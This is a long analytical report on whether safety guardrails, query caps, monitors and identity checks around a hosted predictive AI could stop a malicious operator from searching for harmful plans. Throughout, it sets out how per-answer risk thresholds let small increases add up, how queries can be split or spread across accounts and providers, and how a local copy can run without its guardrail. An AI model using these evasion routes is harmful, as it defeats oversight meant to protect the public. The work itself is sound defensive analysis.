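Wrong answers can also be persuasive. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Adding more judges helps little with such answers because the judges share the same weakness. A scorer that works well in one field also may not work in another. One combined score picked correct answers to 86 to 93 per cent of the mathematics problems, but it did worse than a single judge on graduate-level science questions.

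A stronger proposer can also make the judge's task harder, because its failures look more like successes. On one programming benchmark, the standard tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. Graded scores had a similar problem, but Iyengar could remove it by setting a separate pass mark for each proposer. The Scientist AI's Predictor would also give graded answers, so an operator who upgraded her proposer could adjust her pass mark if she had enough real results to check it against.

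### Open-weight models and misuse in combination

The leading AI companies can refuse to help a malicious operator, so she may have to use an open-weight model as her proposer. How much this hinders her depends on how far such models trail the leading ones at proposing, which may differ from the gap in general ability. *CodeEvolve* (2025) ran a search like AlphaEvolve's with open-weight models and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. This is only a rough guide, because *CodeEvolve* did not rerun AlphaEvolve on the same budget and both kinds of model have improved since. Still, it suggests that open-weight models were already only modestly behind as proposers on problems with a good scorer.

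The hit-rate formula gives the number of extra queries an operator needs when open-weight models lag behind leading ones. If a leading model's suggestions work 20 per cent of the time and an open-weight model's 5 per cent, she needs 59 proposals instead of 14. This is a nuisance, but it will stop her only if queries are scarce or expensive. The lag gives much more protection on tasks where the open-weight model's hit rate is practically zero, which are likely to be the ones that require the most expertise.

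Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe by itself. They concluded that developers should test combinations as well as single models and keep testing after release, because any new model could create new risks. For an honest predictor, this means testing it with the best action-proposing model that anyone can download, and repeating the test when a better one appears.

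The theory of the Scientist AI does not yet cover this advice. Bengio and colleagues state their 2026 guarantee for a single Predictor and leave open whether it would still hold if several Predictors interacted. A proposer from another developer is even further outside the guarantee.

### Hiding the Explainer, shortening queries and rounding answers

A provider could try to make the predictor less useful to outside proposers, or at least avoid supplying a proposer itself. The simplest measure is to hide the Explainer's suggestions and return only the final probability. This makes some sense because the developers don't hold the Explainer to the same safety standard as the Predictor. If its hints would have raised an operator's hit rate from 0.05 to 0.2, she would have to score 59 proposals instead of 14 without them. But honest users would also lose the reasoning behind the answers, which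 Bengio and colleagues value as a way to audit the system. The provider could keep some of that benefit by hiding the reasoning from the public but showing it to auditors.

A limit on query length would make it harder to score a long plan together with all the circumstances that affect it. The mathematics in the 2026 paper already assumes such a limit. But many long plans consist of steps that the predictor can forecast separately. If each of ten steps has a 0.95 chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan has a chance of 0.95^10, or about 0.60. Short descriptions make these forecasts less reliable, and small errors compound. If the predictor gives each step a 0.97 chance instead, the plan appears to have a 0.74 chance. The limit would therefore most hinder plans whose steps depend on each other in ways that a short summary can't capture, but it would also hinder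 a doctor who needs to describe a complicated case.

Rounding the answers hides small differences between plans. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found that finer scores improve the choice among several candidates, so coarser scores should make it worse. But a search can find good plans even with coarse scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 greenhouse settings, a grower who knew the true effect of each setting and picked the best would gain 3.2 tonnes on average. If the grower knew only which settings were in the top 1 per cent, picking one of them at random would add 2.7 tonnes, and a random pick from the top 10 per cent would add 1.8 tonnes.

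Rounding hinders the operator more when every plan is unlikely to succeed. If the provider rounds to the nearest tenth, all plans with less than a 5 per cent chance of success get the same answer, zero. The operator then can't tell that one good idea has raised her chance from 1 to 4 per cent, and she loses the guidance that reduced her search from 1,197 proposals to 144. The same rounding would also prevent a hospital from distinguishing a 1 per cent risk of a fatal side effect from a 4 per cent risk. To preserve such uses, the provider would have to give exact answers to some customers and rounded ones to others, so it would need to know who its customers are.

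## Whether conservative risk bounds stop a search made of many queries

Rounding answers or shortening queries hinders every user. The Scientist AI's guardrail is more selective, because it withholds only answers that seem too risky. But a search consists of thousands of answers, and each may add very little risk.

### The rule for a single answer

The designers first choose a harmful event H and describe it in ordinary language. When a query arrives, the scaffold gets the answer q and has the Predictor estimate the probability of H twice, once supposing that the user receives q and once supposing that the user receives no prediction. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the two estimates in log-odds:

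Δ = logit P(H | c, do(release q)) − logit P(H | c, do(withhold q)),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The context c includes the background given in the query and can include the user's earlier queries. If Δ is at least α, a threshold set by the designers, the scaffold withholds the answer.

If α is 0.1, an answer can multiply the odds of harm by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. A risk of one in a million can therefore rise to 1.1 in a million, a risk of 10 per cent to 10.9 per cent, and a risk of 50 per cent to 52.5 per cent. The rule allows only a tiny absolute increase in risk when the harm is rare, and a larger one when the harm is already likely.

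LawZero illustrates the rule with a user who asks whether certain unnamed steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would lead to a harm on the designers' list, so the user receives the "no prediction" symbol. LawZero doesn't give the risk if the system stays silent, which is needed to calculate Δ. If that risk were one in a million, Δ would be about 13, far above any sensible threshold. If it were 29 per cent, because the user would probably manage without the answer, Δ would be only 0.05, and a guardrail with α = 0.1 would release it.

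Increases in very small risks can also go undetected. To avoid infinite log-odds, the paper replaces any probability below a small number ε with ε. If ε were one in 10,000, an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to 50 in a million would have a Δ of zero. The designers therefore have to set ε well below the risks they care about.

### A bound that heeds every plausible theory

The guardrail's estimates are averages over theories, so they can be too low if the true theory gets little weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious method, which takes the highest estimate of harm that any theory gives. If one of the theories is true, this can't underestimate the risk. But some theories are much less credible than others, so the method has to exclude those that the data have made very implausible.

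Suppose the grower is considering a soil treatment that might kill the bumblebees that pollinate her tomatoes. Three theories about the treatment have posterior probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The risk to the bees is 0.001 under the first theory, 0.01 under the second and 0.40 under the third. The average risk, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is about 0.023.

To get the cautious estimate, the system ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share β of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The three theories' shares are 1, 0.26 and 0.05. If β is 0.01, the system keeps all three and uses the highest estimate, 0.40, as the risk bound. If β is 0.1, it drops the least probable theory and the bound is 0.01, which is less than the average. The method is therefore cautious only if β is small.

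The paper proves that if β is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound never falls below the true risk, for any action or amount of data. Because the guarantee holds for all actions at once, searching among them doesn't weaken it.

However, with 1,024 theories that are equally likely at the start, a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence requires β to be below 0.00005, so even very implausible theories can block an action. The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among those considered. A forum post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that nobody can check this for a system used in open-ended situations without solving much of the original safety problem. Bengio and colleagues say that when the data are independent samples from one unchanging source, the underlying result can be adapted to the available theories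 closest to the truth. But the closest theory could still underestimate the harm.

They tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An agent learns which arms pay best by playing them, but the machine explodes and ends the game if a single payout is too high, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. Each game lasts at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. With a small β, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With β close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average.

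A correct bound on the risk of each action can still leave a high risk over the whole sequence. The most relevant result for a search comes from a guardrail that knew the true theory and so could calculate every risk exactly. When it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10 per cent, the machine still exploded often. If all 25 actions in the game carried a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion would be 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent.

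Bengio and colleagues' paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. No later experiment seems to have tested the bound itself, so the evidence for it is the paper's proofs and its slot machine experiment.

### How small additions mount up

The 2026 paper has the same gap. Bengio and colleagues concede that many releases, each acceptable by itself, could combine into a larger effect. They therefore set a second threshold, A_safe, on how much the system's whole deployment may raise the log-odds of harm compared with a system that never answers. Their safety argument assumes that a perfectly honest Predictor behind its guardrail stays within A_safe, and they say the rule for single answers does not guarantee this.

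Suppose the risk of harm starts at one in a million and each answer adds just under 0.1 to its log-odds, so a guardrail with α = 0.1 releases every answer. If these increases add up, the risk grows as follows.

| Answers released | Odds multiplied by about | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 50 | 150 | 0.015% |
| 100 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 150 | 3.3 million | 77% |

A hundred is a small number for a search, since the grower's season of weekly replanning used 45,500 answers. If α is lowered to 0.01, the operator only needs ten times as many answers to reach the same risk.

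Whether the additions sum depends partly on what information the guardrail has. If it evaluates every query as though it were the user's first, the total can be smaller or larger than the sum. The user may learn nothing new from the hundredth question about nearly the same plan. But two facts may be useless separately and dangerous together, and since each then has a Δ of about zero, the user gets both.

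If the context includes the user's history, the guardrail can detect the danger when the user asks for the second fact. But it compares the risk of releasing that answer with the risk of withholding it, given that the user already has all the earlier answers. The baseline risk rises with each release, and the increases add up almost exactly to the total. A guardrail that has the full history but applies only a threshold per answer will therefore still allow the 2.2 per cent in the table.

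The answers in a search can also replace one another, which keeps each Δ small. Suppose an operator has perfect forecasts for 50 actions whose effects follow a normal distribution. On average, the best action is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean and the second best is 1.85. If the guardrail withholds only the best action's score, the operator can take the second best and keep about 82 per cent of her gain. If it withholds one score at random, she loses less than half a per cent on average. The 50 answers together may therefore help her a great deal, even though withholding any one of them would have little effect.

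### Keeping a running total

Bengio and colleagues suggest two ways of dividing A_safe among the answers in a deployment of limited length. The provider can give every answer the same small threshold, or it can keep an online risk budget, adding up the Δ of each release and stopping when the total reaches the limit. They leave the details, such as when to reset the total, to future work. Either method requires a proof of how the effects of individual answers combine.

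Suppose the limit is 1, so that the odds of harm can rise at most 2.7-fold. If the limit is divided equally among 45,500 answers, each can add about 0.00002. That would stop the search, but it would also block a person who asks only one question, with a Δ of 0.001. With a running total, she would get her answer. The operator in the table would get ten answers and then be refused any more that add to the risk, but could still ask questions with a Δ of zero.

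| Rule | What the provider needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold per answer | The current query, and earlier answers for a good estimate | Small additions accumulate |
| Equal share for each answer | The greatest number of answers it will release | Refuses moderately risky single questions |
| Running total | Every answer this user has received, under any account | Heavy honest use can exhaust it |

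The provider can store the total as one number per user, but it needs the user's whole history to calculate the next Δ correctly, because the effect of an answer depends on what the user already knows. The provider also has to recognise when several accounts belong to the same user. Resetting the total every month would let an operator with a limit of 1 accumulate an addition of 10 in ten months, if she could wait that long.

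Limiting each user separately is not enough to keep the whole system within its limit, either, because A_safe covers everyone the system serves. If H is a disaster that any of a million users could cause, an equal division gives each user only a millionth of the allowance. The provider would do better to base each user's share on estimated risk, but then it needs to know something about each user's intentions.

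Developers of guardrails for ordinary AI agents have begun to account for an agent's earlier actions. *DreamGuard* (2026) scores the immediate danger of an agent's next action and, separately, the risk that has built up over the steps so far, because actions that look harmless one at a time can lead to a hazard together. *CORA* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate mobile phones, uses examples with known outcomes to convert a stated harm budget into a threshold for risk scores. Actions above the threshold go to another model, which can stop them or ask for confirmation. Earlier actions in a task don't use up any of this budget. Both systems also have access to the agent's task and proposed actions, whereas the provider of a hosted predictor sees only the queries, not what the operator does.

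### Queries whose purpose is unknown

Many queries in a malicious search would look innocent. Anyone might ask how long a delivery will take or whether a council will approve a permit, and the guardrail can only estimate the probability that the person asking has a harmful aim.

Suppose that one in 100,000 people who send a certain query has such an aim, and that the answer raises that person's chance of success from 10 to 15 per cent. If H means that this user causes harm, the answer raises the probability of H from 1 to 1.5 in a million. Δ is about 0.41, so a guardrail with α = 0.1 refuses everyone who sends the query, nearly all of them honest. If H means that harm of this kind happens anywhere, and H already has a probability of one in 10,000 from other causes, the same answer has a Δ of only 0.005 and the guardrail allows it for everyone. The wording of H can therefore matter more than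 the choice of α.

The guardrail can use a user's earlier queries to infer her aims. If those queries made a harmful aim a hundred times more likely, Δ under the broader definition would rise from 0.005 to 0.22, and the guardrail would withhold the answer. Contextualization should also help, because the Predictor need not assume that a stated purpose is true. This defence is weaker when an operator's queries resemble those of many honest customers, as questions about deliveries and permits do.

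### Help that makes little difference

The guardrail measures how much an answer adds to the risk, so it tends to allow answers that help someone who is likely to succeed anyway. If an answer raises an operator's chance of success from 60 to 62 per cent, Δ is 0.08 and the guardrail allows it. It blocks an answer that raises a less able operator's chance from 1 to 3 per cent, because Δ is then 1.1, although both answers add two percentage points.

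*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes two definitions of harm. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms someone only if she would have been better off without it. On the causal account, the decision has to be a cause of the harm. The paper's formula for the causal account gives the probability that the decision would lead to harm in cases where the baseline would have been harmless. If the answers never hurt the operators' chances, this probability is 0.02/0.40, or 5 per cent, for the able operator and 0.02/0.99, or about 2 per cent, for the other. The able operator's answer therefore counts as the more harmful one, whereas log-odds rank it as the less harmful.

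Neither measure solves the problem when there are several providers. If two companies host equally good predictors, each may forecast that the other will answer any query it refuses. Each then estimates that its own answer adds almost no risk, so both answer. A defender of the guardrail could say that refusing is pointless if the other company will answer. Refusing together would still help, so the companies could agree to calculate Δ against a world in which neither answers.

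A provider could also add an absolute limit and withhold any answer after which the probability of harm exceeds, say, 5 per cent. This would settle LawZero's toxin case whatever the baseline. It would also deny forecasts to emergency planners and others dealing with disasters that are already likely, unless the provider exempted them.

### Harm estimates as a score to maximise

The guardrail needs accurate forecasts of harm to work well, and those forecasts would also help someone who wants to cause harm. If users could freely query the probability of H under any action, an operator could make H the goal of her search.

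The provider can keep the guardrail's own estimates private. It can also have the guardrail check the effect of answers to direct questions about harm before releasing them, as it would for any other question. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest using another instance of the Scientist AI to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm. But safety engineers and regulators have good reasons to ask which actions are most dangerous, and strict filtering would make the system less useful to them.

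Giving such users a cautious risk bound instead of an honest probability might help, because the bound warns of possible harm but is a poor guide to which action is most likely to cause it. The soil treatment had a bound of 0.40 when all three theories counted, but its average risk was 0.023. Suppose a second treatment has a 0.10 risk to the bees under every theory. Someone who tried to kill the bees by choosing the treatment with the highest bound would pick the first, although the second is over four times as likely to kill them. But she could avoid this mistake if the predictor also gave her honest probabilities for ordinary outcomes from which she could work out the risk to the bees.

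Refusals can also reveal information. If the guardrail refuses only when the answer would be useful to a malicious user, a refusal suggests what the answer was. The provider could reduce this leak by deciding whether to refuse from the question alone. It could also return the same "no prediction" symbol for refusals and for cases where the Predictor is too uncertain, which would make a refusal harder to interpret.

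Because of the optimizer's curse, a search for plans that the guardrail will accept also tends to favour plans whose harm the guardrail underestimates. The exact bound in the 2024 paper would resist this, but a neural network can only approximate that bound. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a plain-language account of the 2024 paper, lists as an open question how to ensure that an agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating the Predictor's error in its own risk forecasts and lowering the guardrail's threshold where that error may be large.

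### Running the model without its guardrail

The guardrail is part of the scaffold, so an operator with her own copy of the Predictor can leave it out. She then gets every answer, regardless of α or the running total. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* similarly argues that keeping goal-giving scaffolds away from the predictor is a matter of governance, which no theorem about training can settle.

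Building caution into the Predictor itself, for example by training it to give wrong or vague answers to dangerous queries, would make it dishonest and violate consequence-invariance. The Scientist AI therefore depends more on controlled access than a model trained to refuse such queries does, although people can sometimes remove that model's refusals. With a hosted predictor, the provider runs the scaffold and can apply the guardrail to every query.

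### What caution costs honest users

Any guardrail makes mistakes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for any non-trivial class of dangerous program behaviour, no algorithm can block every program in the class and only those. A finite blacklist can't even block them all, while a guardrail that refuses everything does but is useless. The theorem covers every possible program, so it doesn't show how often a guardrail would err on the queries people actually send.

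Ray (2026) explains in *What Can Be Enforced?* that, for a fixed stream of requests, the best available trade-off between blocking harmless requests and missing dangerous ones can be calculated. Suppose a provider receives a million queries a day, ten of them malicious. A strict setting that catches 99 per cent of malicious queries and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others would refuse about 10,000 harmless queries a day. A looser setting that catches 90 per cent and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent would refuse about 1,000 harmless queries and miss one malicious query a day on average. If the malicious queries belong to a search, the one that gets through may be enough, since the operator can often do without the other answers.

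Ray also shows that such figures can mislead once refusals change what the agent proposes next. An operator can change her plan after a refusal, so the guardrail's results on recorded queries may not predict how well it would work against her. The provider would need to test it against people who respond to its decisions.

Refusals are likely to hurt honest users most when their work concerns danger, as it does for toxicologists, doctors and safety inspectors. A doctor who can't find out how likely a drug is to damage a patient's liver still has to decide whether to prescribe it, so a refusal can itself cause harm. Bengio and colleagues say their formula assumes that withholding an answer is the conservative choice. They say situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

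A running total has its own drawback, because small overestimates of risk also add up. If the guardrail mistakenly assigns a Δ of 0.001 to each harmless query, a hospital that sends 1,000 queries a day will use up a limit of 1 on the first day. The provider could give the hospital a much higher limit, but anyone who misused the hospital's account would then have that limit too.

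## Query budgets, cost and detection of search-like use

A guardrail with a running total has to forecast the harm from every answer. The provider of a hosted predictor can also use blunter measures, such as limiting how many questions a user asks, charging for them, and checking its logs for signs of a search.

### Daily caps

With a cap of 1,000 queries a day, the grower's 9,050-query search would take ten days. With a cap of 100 it would take 91 days, longer than the ten weeks she wants to plan. But she can make the search smaller. If she changes the settings every two weeks instead of every week, she has five decisions to plan and needs 4,050 queries. Alternatively, if a proposer suggests five promising settings for each partial plan, instead of her trying all 50, she needs 830. If a language model writes whole plans and one in twenty works, she needs 59.

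| Search | Queries | Days at 1,000 a day | Days at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 20 partial plans, weekly decisions | 9,050 | 10 | 91 |
| Best 20 partial plans, fortnightly decisions | 4,050 | 5 | 41 |
| Best 20 partial plans, five suggestions for each | 830 | 1 | 9 |
| Single best partial plan | 500 | 1 | 5 |
| Whole plans from a good proposer | 59 | 1 | 1 |

A smaller search finds modestly worse plans. With perfect forecasts, capping the search at 50 candidates instead of 1,000 reduces the average gain by about 30 per cent.

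Query caps work better against an operator with a weak proposer. If one proposal in 100,000 works, she needs about 300,000 queries for a good chance of finding one that works, which would take more than eight years at 100 a day. Caps also hinder replanning. A cap of 1,000 a day allows 7,000 queries a week, but the grower's first three weekly searches need 9,050, 8,050 and 7,050, so she would have to act before each search was finished.

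Many honest users need far more queries than the grower does. A drug company comparing 100,000 compounds would have to wait 100 days under the looser cap. The provider would probably make an exception, and would then need a way to tell a real drug company from someone posing as one.

### Budgets that count information

Under a cap on the number of questions, a question about tomorrow's weather counts equally with one that settles which of two plans will work. The provider could instead measure how much information each answer reveals. Differential privacy, a method for answering questions about a database while revealing little about any person in it, already works this way. Suppose a hospital adds random noise to the number of its patients who have diabetes before publishing it, so that adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of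 at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the probability changes by at most about 10.5 per cent. The ε values of separate answers add up, so ten such answers use up a budget of 1, and the hospital then stops answering.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models. It starts with a set of forbidden questions and measures how much more confident a user becomes in the right answer to one of them. If her confidence rises from p₀ to p, the leak is p × ln(p/p₀). A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 leaks about 2, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 leaks only about 0.02, because she is still very unlikely to pick the right answer. The paper proves that if each answer leaks at most ε on average, k answers leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. In the simplest cases that term is zero.

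Glukhov and colleagues also describe a defence that keeps the leak within such a limit by returning the real answer with probability t and otherwise returning nothing. Suppose the provider wants the total leak from 9,050 answers to stay below 1, so each answer may leak about 0.00011. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, t has to be 0.00022, and the operator gets about two real answers to her 9,050 questions. This would stop the search, but honest users would lose the same share of answers wherever the provider applied the rule. Glukhov and colleagues prove that defences of this kind always trade off some usefulness for safety.

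The analogy with privacy also has a weak point. A hospital can protect its patients by adding a little noise to its statistics, because a statistic about thousands of people hardly depends on any one of them. But the grower wants to know which settings will give a large crop, and the provider can't hide that with noise without making the predictor useless to her. The provider usually doesn't know an operator's harmful goal in advance, so it can't list the answers to protect.

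Limiting all information, regardless of subject, would not work either, because a plan contains so little of it. In principle, 57 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of the 9.8 × 10^16 ten-week plans if each answer halves the number that remain, though no real predictor could answer such questions with certainty.

Even the mathematics of the analogy depends on how one measures leakage. *Differential Privacy* (2011) proves that differential privacy limits leakage under one measure, but *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (2012) shows that it gives no general guarantee under two others. A provider would have to choose a measure before it could promise to limit leakage.

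### What a search costs

Nobody sells the Scientist AI's forecasts yet, so any cost estimate has to use language model prices. Suppose a small model costs $1 per million tokens (word fragments) it reads and $5 per million it writes, and a large one costs $5 and $25, roughly in line with what commercial providers charge. A query costs about a twentieth of a cent if the small model reads 500 tokens and writes five. It costs 51 cents if the large model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

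| Search | Short queries | Long reasoning queries |
|---|---|---|
| 59 whole plans | $0.03 | $30 |
| One search of 9,050 queries | $5 | $4,600 |
| A season of weekly replanning, 45,500 queries | $24 | $23,000 |
| Every full plan | $51 trillion | $50,000 trillion |

If short queries give good enough forecasts, the price will stop almost nobody. A bill of $4,600 might deter someone acting alone with little money, and $23,000 would deter more people, but neither would deter a company, a well-funded criminal group or a government. The operator can also save money by scoring all 9,050 candidates with short queries and checking only the best 100 with long ones, for about $56 in total. Price is therefore a serious barrier mainly for operators with little money whose problems need long reasoning at every step, and it limits small university laboratories with honest questions in the same way.

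A provider could instead require more computation per query as a user extracts more information. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, as a defence against people who copy a model by recording its answers. The user's computer must solve a puzzle before the server releases an answer. The provider trains several models on its data and has them vote on each query. A split vote means that the answer reveals more about the data. The server keeps a running total of the information revealed to each user and sets harder puzzles as that total rises. Each extra step in difficulty doubles the expected work.

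In experiments with small image classifiers, the totals of users who were trying to copy the model grew up to seven times faster than those of ordinary users. Copying took up to 100 times as much computing as before, while the burden on ordinary users less than doubled. But the method depends on copiers asking unusual questions. A malicious operator searching for a greenhouse plan might ask only ordinary questions, on which the models agree. A scientist working at the edge of current knowledge would often ask questions on which the models disagree, and could therefore have to do more computing than the malicious operator.

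### What a search looks like in the logs

The grower first asks 50 times whether her yield will exceed her target, changing only the temperature, watering and lighting. Her next thousand questions build on the 20 combinations that scored best, and the best scores tend to rise from one round to the next. A provider that keeps both questions and answers could look for this pattern.

Honest researchers produce the same pattern of queries. A drug company might ask how likely each of 10,000 compounds is to lower blood pressure, then ask about variants of the most promising ones. An engineer checking whether a bridge will carry a load might change one assumption at a time to see which matters most (sensitivity analysis). A chemist planning a series of experiments would use each forecast to choose which experiment to ask about next. Fornasiere and colleagues want the Scientist AI to answer questions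 such as whether a drug will treat a lung disease, and drug developers usually have more than one candidate to ask about.

A detector that recognises searches will therefore flag many people who are using the system as its developers intended. To pick out the malicious users, it also has to judge the content of their questions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends a narrower signal, repeated near-copies of requests that a system has already refused. This signal would not flag most of the drug company's queries, but it would also miss a malicious search in which every question looked innocent enough to get an answer.

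### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose 10 of a provider's million users are malicious. A detector catches 99 per cent of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest ones. On average it flags 9.9 malicious users and about 1,000 honest ones. Only about one flag in 100 is right, because honest users outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one.

The provider can't cut off everyone the detector flags, because it would lose about 100 honest customers for every malicious one. It could have people review the flags instead. At half an hour each, this would take about 500 hours, which a large company could manage once a month. Review would only work if the reviewers could tell malicious customers from honest ones.

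A second test could help a great deal, especially if it checked something other than query patterns, such as who pays for the account. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 9.8 malicious users and only one honest user would fail both. Two tests of query patterns won't have independent errors, because the drug company is likely to fail both.

### Monitors that read a whole history

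Several groups have used language models to test monitors that judge a series of queries together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, simulated harmful and harmless users, each with 10 to 400 past queries. For each user, the monitor selected up to 30 of the most suspicious queries, and a language model used them to judge whether the user was harmful.

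Brown and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. With Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model, as the judge, the AUC was 0.71 for separate queries and 0.86 for users. With a smaller model trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. They also found that people who expect such monitoring can make it much less reliable.

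*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) uses expert lists of the components each kind of harm requires. Its detector tracks which components a user has obtained across all sessions and flags the user when the list is complete enough. In 336 test cases, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6 per cent of harmful users, and 96.2 per cent of its flags were right. *Magnet* caught 75.0 per cent, and its overall score implies that about 95 per cent of its flags were right.

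These figures come from a balanced test set. If that means half the cases were harmful, *Magnet* wrongly flagged about 3.6 per cent of the harmless ones. At the same error rate, with only 10 malicious users in a million, about one flag in 5,000 would be correct. The method may also work less well for a predictor than for a chatbot, because it looks for things the model has produced, such as text or code. A search produces thousands of probabilities, and experts can't easily list in advance which of them would complete a harmful plan.

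The largest of these tests, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. Some transcripts contained a harmful task split into harmless-looking requests. With false alarms limited to 10 per cent, a monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78 per cent of these tasks, and one given the whole conversation caught 96 per cent. Conversation history clearly helps, although one language model wrote all the conversations, and real ones may be harder to judge. Pramod and colleagues also note that misuse is rare in practice. A 10 per cent false-alarm rate would flag 100,000 of every million honest users.

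They also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. The monitor that read the whole conversation raised it between the first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 17 per cent of the harmful cases, and the best monitor did so in 50 per cent. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparations that were harmless in themselves. A provider faces the same timing problem with a search. If it waits until the aim is clear, the operator may already have her plan, but after the first 50 queries it may have little evidence that she isn't a grower.

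### Evidence from attempts to copy models

Providers have more practical experience with bulk copying. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is normal when a company uses its own models, but competitors can also do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic noticed highly repetitive requests aimed at a few valuable abilities, and some of the accounts shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Anthropic detected one campaign while it was still running.

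This shows that a provider can find repetitive use across many accounts, at least when there is a lot of it. But 16 million exchanges is nearly 1,800 times as many as the grower's search needs. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each over the whole period, so a daily cap of 1,000 per account might have made little difference.

An operator can also divide her queries among several providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in a joint 2026 advisory on the distillation of American models that Chinese developers spread their copying over several providers to avoid detection at any one of them. Providers can respond by sharing information, as Anthropic says it does with other AI laboratories and cloud companies. Providers of a predictor would then be sharing details about customers whose questions may be commercial secrets.

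*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines what a provider can detect when it can't tell which accounts belong together. The researchers tested a monitor on real chat traffic and trained a small model on the answers from each simulated campaign to compare the risk of detection with what the copier gained. They conclude that monitoring is worthwhile but "a filter, not a wall". Their monitor responds to coordinated changes of topic, so a customer who tests a model from ten accounts looks just like someone copying it.

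Another approach, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), compares all the traffic in a given period with earlier harmless traffic, so it can detect a campaign that involves several users. A campaign of millions of queries may change the overall mix enough to be detected, but 9,050 queries would probably be too few to notice at a busy provider.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that copiers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. The figures are the company's own, but a reduction of that size would be a considerable success. A Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), says the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. That restriction would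 not stop a search. Copiers want the reasoning because they can train on it, but the grower's program needs only the final probability, which the provider can't withhold without withholding the product itself.

### Checking who the user is

Identity checks make caps and monitoring more effective because the provider can apply both to a person instead of an account. OpenAI uses such checks for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives security researchers abilities that it restricts for other users. The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity verification and later added tiers for people who provide more evidence that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants must show government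 identification. Members who don't meet the security requirements return to the standard level of access.

Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individual members also need a paid plan and a physical security key. These rules applied to existing members from 1 October 2026. The key makes it harder for someone else to take over a trusted account, and a predictor's provider could require one for a hospital with a high query limit. Organisations go through a separate process. In an earlier scheme, OpenAI required organisations to verify their identity before they could use its latest models. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* expected this to tie each developer to one organisation, which would make it harder to collect accounts.

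A provider of a scientific predictor could copy this arrangement, with a low cap for the public and higher ones for laboratories it has checked. Such checks could also improve the base rate. If one of 5,000 verified users were malicious, about one in six flags from the detector with 99 per cent detection and 0.1 per cent false alarms would be correct. This may be optimistic, since a group of professional researchers will contain many more people who search, which will probably raise the false-alarm rate.

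An identity check also can't show what someone intends to do. A qualified chemist with a clean record can have a harmful aim, and people change their minds after they get access. But the check forces the operator to risk being identified or to use someone else's identity. For a person who fears prosecution, that may be a stronger deterrent than the price. Honest users lose some privacy, and some of them, such as researchers without an institution, may not get access.

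### Substitutes and copies

The provider can limit the number of answers an operator gets, but not what she does with them. The grower's program could record its 9,050 questions and answers and train a small model to predict the answers from the settings. Engineers routinely do this when a simulation is slow or expensive. She could then search through a million plans on her own computer and use the provider's predictor only to check the best few.

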